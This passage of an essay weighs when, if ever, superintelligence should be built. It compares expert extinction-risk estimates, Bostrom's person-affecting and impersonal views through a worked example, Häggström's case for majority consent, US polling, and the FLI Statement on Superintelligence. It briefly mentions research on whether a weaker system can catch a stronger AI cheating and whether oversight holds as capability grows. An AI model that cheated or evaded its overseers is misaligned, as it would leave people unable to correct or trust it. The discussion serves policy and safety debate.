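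Smaller events can provide some evidence. The panel's median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. If such events are much rarer or more common than the experts expected, we will have reason to adjust our trust in them. Koçak and colleagues' results also suggest where research could help. Two of the causal beliefs behind the higher risk estimates concern whether good behavior carries over to harder tasks and whether a weaker system can catch a stronger one cheating, and experiments can test both.

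For now, it makes sense to try a range of probabilities and see whether the decision changes. Each probability also has to measure the risk used in the calculation. Bostrom's formula uses the risk from launching a superintelligence, while Hubinger's estimate covers a decade in which one might not be launched. Someone who gave a 10% chance of extinction within ten years, all of it from superintelligence, and a 50% chance of a launch in that time would have to divide the first figure by the second and use 20% in the formula.

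The decision depends on which risk estimate is used. A 1% risk is below Jones's main cutoffs but above the 0.28% that Growiec and Prettner's planner would accept. A 10% risk is too high for Jones if AI only makes people richer, but acceptable if AI also halves mortality. A 50% risk is too high to go ahead by nearly all the economists' calculations, though by Bostrom's, launching is still better than never launching if distant years count in full.

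Using only the median expert's estimate would be a mistake. If we thought 2% and 50% were equally likely to be the right estimate, the expected risk would be 26%. Skeptics therefore have to be confident that high estimates like Irving's are wrong, as well as having a low estimate of their own.

### If people not yet born count

Koçak and colleagues found little disagreement about values because the speakers they studied were mostly arguing about whether a catastrophe would happen. Values matter much more once people agree on a probability and have to decide how long to wait.

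Bostrom's 2026 paper takes the person-affecting view and counts only people who already exist. His 2003 paper, *Astronomical Waste*, explored the *impersonal view*, which counts the welfare of everyone who might ever live, including people who may never be born. He observed that if the future could contain vast numbers of happy people among the stars, each year of delay is a huge loss because it wastes resources that could have supported them. But a delay of a few decades loses a tiny part of a future that could last billions of years, whereas extinction loses all of it. Bostrom concluded that someone who wants to maximize total welfare should put safety ahead of speed, and that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. Even if the future lasts only a billion years, a one-point better chance of reaching it is worth ten million years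 of it.

The two views can lead to opposite conclusions about the same choice. Suppose a superintelligence launched today would carry a 20% risk of extinction, and 50 years of safety work would lower that risk only to 19%. Suppose also, as Bostrom (2026) does, that a successful launch would give everyone alive at the time another 1,400 years of life on average, and that 2.5% of people die each year before the launch. Finally, suppose that if humanity survives, a billion people will live on Earth at any time for the next billion years.

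| | Launch now | Wait 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction at launch | 20% | 19% |
| Expected remaining life of a person alive today | 1,120 years | about 350 years |
| Expected years lived by everyone, now and in future | 800 million billion | 810 million billion |

Waiting would be a disaster for people alive today, because about 71% of them would die before the launch. Together, the 8 billion would lose roughly 6 trillion years of life. But the one-point fall in risk is worth 10,000 trillion years of life to future generations, about 1,600 times as much. Even someone who gave each future person a thousandth of the weight of a living person should wait.

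The example also holds for futures much shorter than a billion years. If the population stayed at 8 billion, waiting would come out ahead as long as humanity could otherwise expect to last about 77,000 years, which is much less time than our species has already existed.

The person-affecting view fits the common belief that a bad act must be bad for somebody. A couple who decide against having children don't seem to wrong the child they might have had. Doctors treat the patients they have, without weighing the interests of those patients' possible descendants. However, the view has trouble with choices that affect people who will be born later. If a government buried nuclear waste in a container that would leak in 200 years, the people it poisoned would count for nothing today because none of them has been born. The same problem arises with a ten-year wait for superintelligence. About 1.3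 billion babies would be born in that time and would face the launch like everyone else, yet their interests wouldn't count in a decision made now on Bostrom's terms.

The impersonal view treats people equally whenever they are born, and it explains why extinction seems so much worse than a disaster that leaves survivors. Its main weakness is that it can require almost any sacrifice from people alive today. With a future as large as the one in the example, cutting extinction risk by a millionth of one percentage point would be worth 100 million lives. Bostrom made essentially this claim in 2013. Häggström wrote in 2016 that he would feel "extremely uneasy" if politicians took one of Bostrom's older claims of this kind literally, so he has objected to Bostrom's conclusions under both views. The impersonal view can also rank an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living above a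 smaller one that flourishes, which many philosophers consider a reason to reject it.

This view doesn't always favor waiting, either. Suppose other dangers carried a 0.1% annual risk of extinction that a superintelligence could remove. A 50-year delay that lowered the risk from AI by one percentage point would then add almost five points of risk from those other dangers. The forecasting panel's median expert attributed only about 30% of this century's catastrophic risk to AI if progress is slow, so most of it would come from other sources. The view also doesn't support forgoing superintelligence forever if a well-behaved one would make the long future much better.

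Most people probably hold neither view in pure form. They care more about their families than about strangers in the year 50,000, but would still consider the end of humanity a loss beyond the deaths it involved. Even a thousandth of the weight is enough in the example, so anyone who gives future people real weight should side with the impersonal view on long delays, if those delays lower the total risk of extinction.

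### Consent from a solid majority

Weighing everyone's interests is different from asking what they want. In his 2025 paper *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström argues that building superintelligence requires informed consent. He accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a blanket prohibition. He thinks consent from "a solid majority of the world's population" is a reasonable condition for the most momentous action in human history. He finds it shockingly elitist that Bostrom's paper on timing never mentions consent.

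The surgery comparison shows that consent is missing. A surgeon may perform a very dangerous operation on a patient who understands the danger and agrees, but calculating that a town's average resident would live longer does not entitle her to operate on the whole town. Irving told Reed that fewer than ten people, mainly company chiefs and national leaders, could slow AI development if they agreed to. If so, they are making this choice for everyone else when they continue.

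A majority vote isn't consent in the medical sense, because the people who voted no would face the risk too. It is more like a law, which binds even those who opposed it. Majority approval is a sensible standard for a choice the whole world has to share, but it leaves out children and future generations. On the impersonal view, a majority of living adults could agree to a gamble and still wrong the people who would never exist if it failed.

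One reply is that no earlier technology met this standard. Nobody held a vote on the car, which now contributes to more than a million deaths a year. The nearest precedent to superintelligence may be the first atomic bomb test, in July 1945. Nobody asked the public about it, though physicists on the Manhattan Project had considered whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere and concluded that it could not. But they had a calculation based on known physics that other physicists could check, and no comparable calculation exists for superintelligence.

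People could also give or withdraw their agreement to cars while cars were in use. Cities added speed limits and governments required seat belts after seeing how people died. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI will develop as other technologies have, ordinary politics can do the same for AI, and Häggström's standard is unnecessarily strict. But agreement has to come first if MIRI is right that the decisive mistake would be permanent, because nobody would be left to withdraw it. The precedent argument therefore works only if AI is the same kind of technology as earlier ones, which is itself in dispute.

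The other reply is that delay also kills people who didn't consent to it. If a superintelligence could prevent most of today's deaths, banning it would kill people as surely as blocking a good drug does. This is a serious objection to treating a pause as the choice that needs no justification. Many people think killing someone is worse than failing to save them, but a government that stops others from building a cure is doing more than failing to save people.

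Still, the objection doesn't justify letting a company decide alone. If both choices impose deaths on people who didn't agree to them, that is all the more reason to ask people which they prefer. Irving also thinks we would lose less by pausing than it sounds. He expects people to spend years learning to make better use of existing models, which would bring large economic gains even if nobody trained a new one. But he admits there is a tradeoff, and it would be painful for old people if a superintelligence could cure aging, which he thinks is possible.

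### What polls measure

Most evidence about public opinion comes from the United States. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026, in which between 55% and 77% of adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. In one of them, which the Associated Press and the research center NORC published in October, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought its speed was about right and 8% thought it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

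Support for stopping is weaker. In September, Politico's pollsters asked 2,064 adults whether AI development should pause because AI is already "good enough" or continue for the sake of its benefits. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 48% chose pausing and 31% chose continuing. About two thirds saw at least a moderate risk that AI would eventually destroy humanity, and 17% considered this outcome almost certain. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

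These results are good evidence that AI companies don't have the public's agreement to go as fast as possible, but much weaker evidence of what people would choose if someone explained the stakes. No respondent was asked whether they would accept a stated chance of extinction in exchange for a cure for aging. Informed consent would also require telling people what that chance is, and experts' estimates range from well under 1% to 50%.

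A survey of national security professionals came closer by comparing the risk they saw with the risk they would tolerate. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that most of them saw the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe as already at or above what they would accept to pursue American leadership in AI. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, supported the survey, and national security professionals are not typical of the public. But the comparison is the right one, and pollsters could ask the public to make it too.

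Elected governments can legitimately decide about most technologies on their voters' behalf. But the Trump administration's rejection of a slowdown, partly out of fear of losing to China, doesn't settle the question of consent to superintelligence, since Americans are only about 4% of the people who would face the risk. Polls of Americans can't show what most of humanity wants, either. In international surveys, people in China and Indonesia have been far more positive about AI than Americans, so a worldwide vote might favor going faster than the American polls suggest.

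### Two conditions for lifting a ban

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which turns the demands for safety and consent into a policy. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Its early signatories included Bengio and fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, along with politicians and celebrities who disagree on most other issues. The ban would still allow narrower AI, including many of the tools that might lead to cures.

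The first condition, like MIRI's demand, requires agreement among scientists, and goes further only because it is paired with the second condition. Under either proposal, if nobody can check estimates of extinction risk, scientists might never agree, and a temporary ban could last indefinitely. They would be more likely to agree on questions about specific mechanisms, such as whether an oversight method still works when the system is more capable than its supervisor. Irving's nonprofit plans to study such questions with mathematical models and small experiments. He says that discovering a method can't work would also be useful.

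Scientists are not close to the required consensus. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favored slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems.

The second condition addresses Häggström's demand, but the statement doesn't define "strong" or specify whose agreement counts. A treaty could, for example, require ratification by countries with two thirds of the world's population. That would be more practical than a global referendum, though some of those governments aren't accountable to their people. Bostrom's worry that a pause could become permanent applies to voters too.

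Public agreement also matters only if someone can act on a refusal. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that the world lacks the technical and political tools to slow AI development deliberately. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools. They did not ask for a ban, and someone who wants superintelligence soon could sign the same request, since the tools would also be needed if a launch went wrong halfway.
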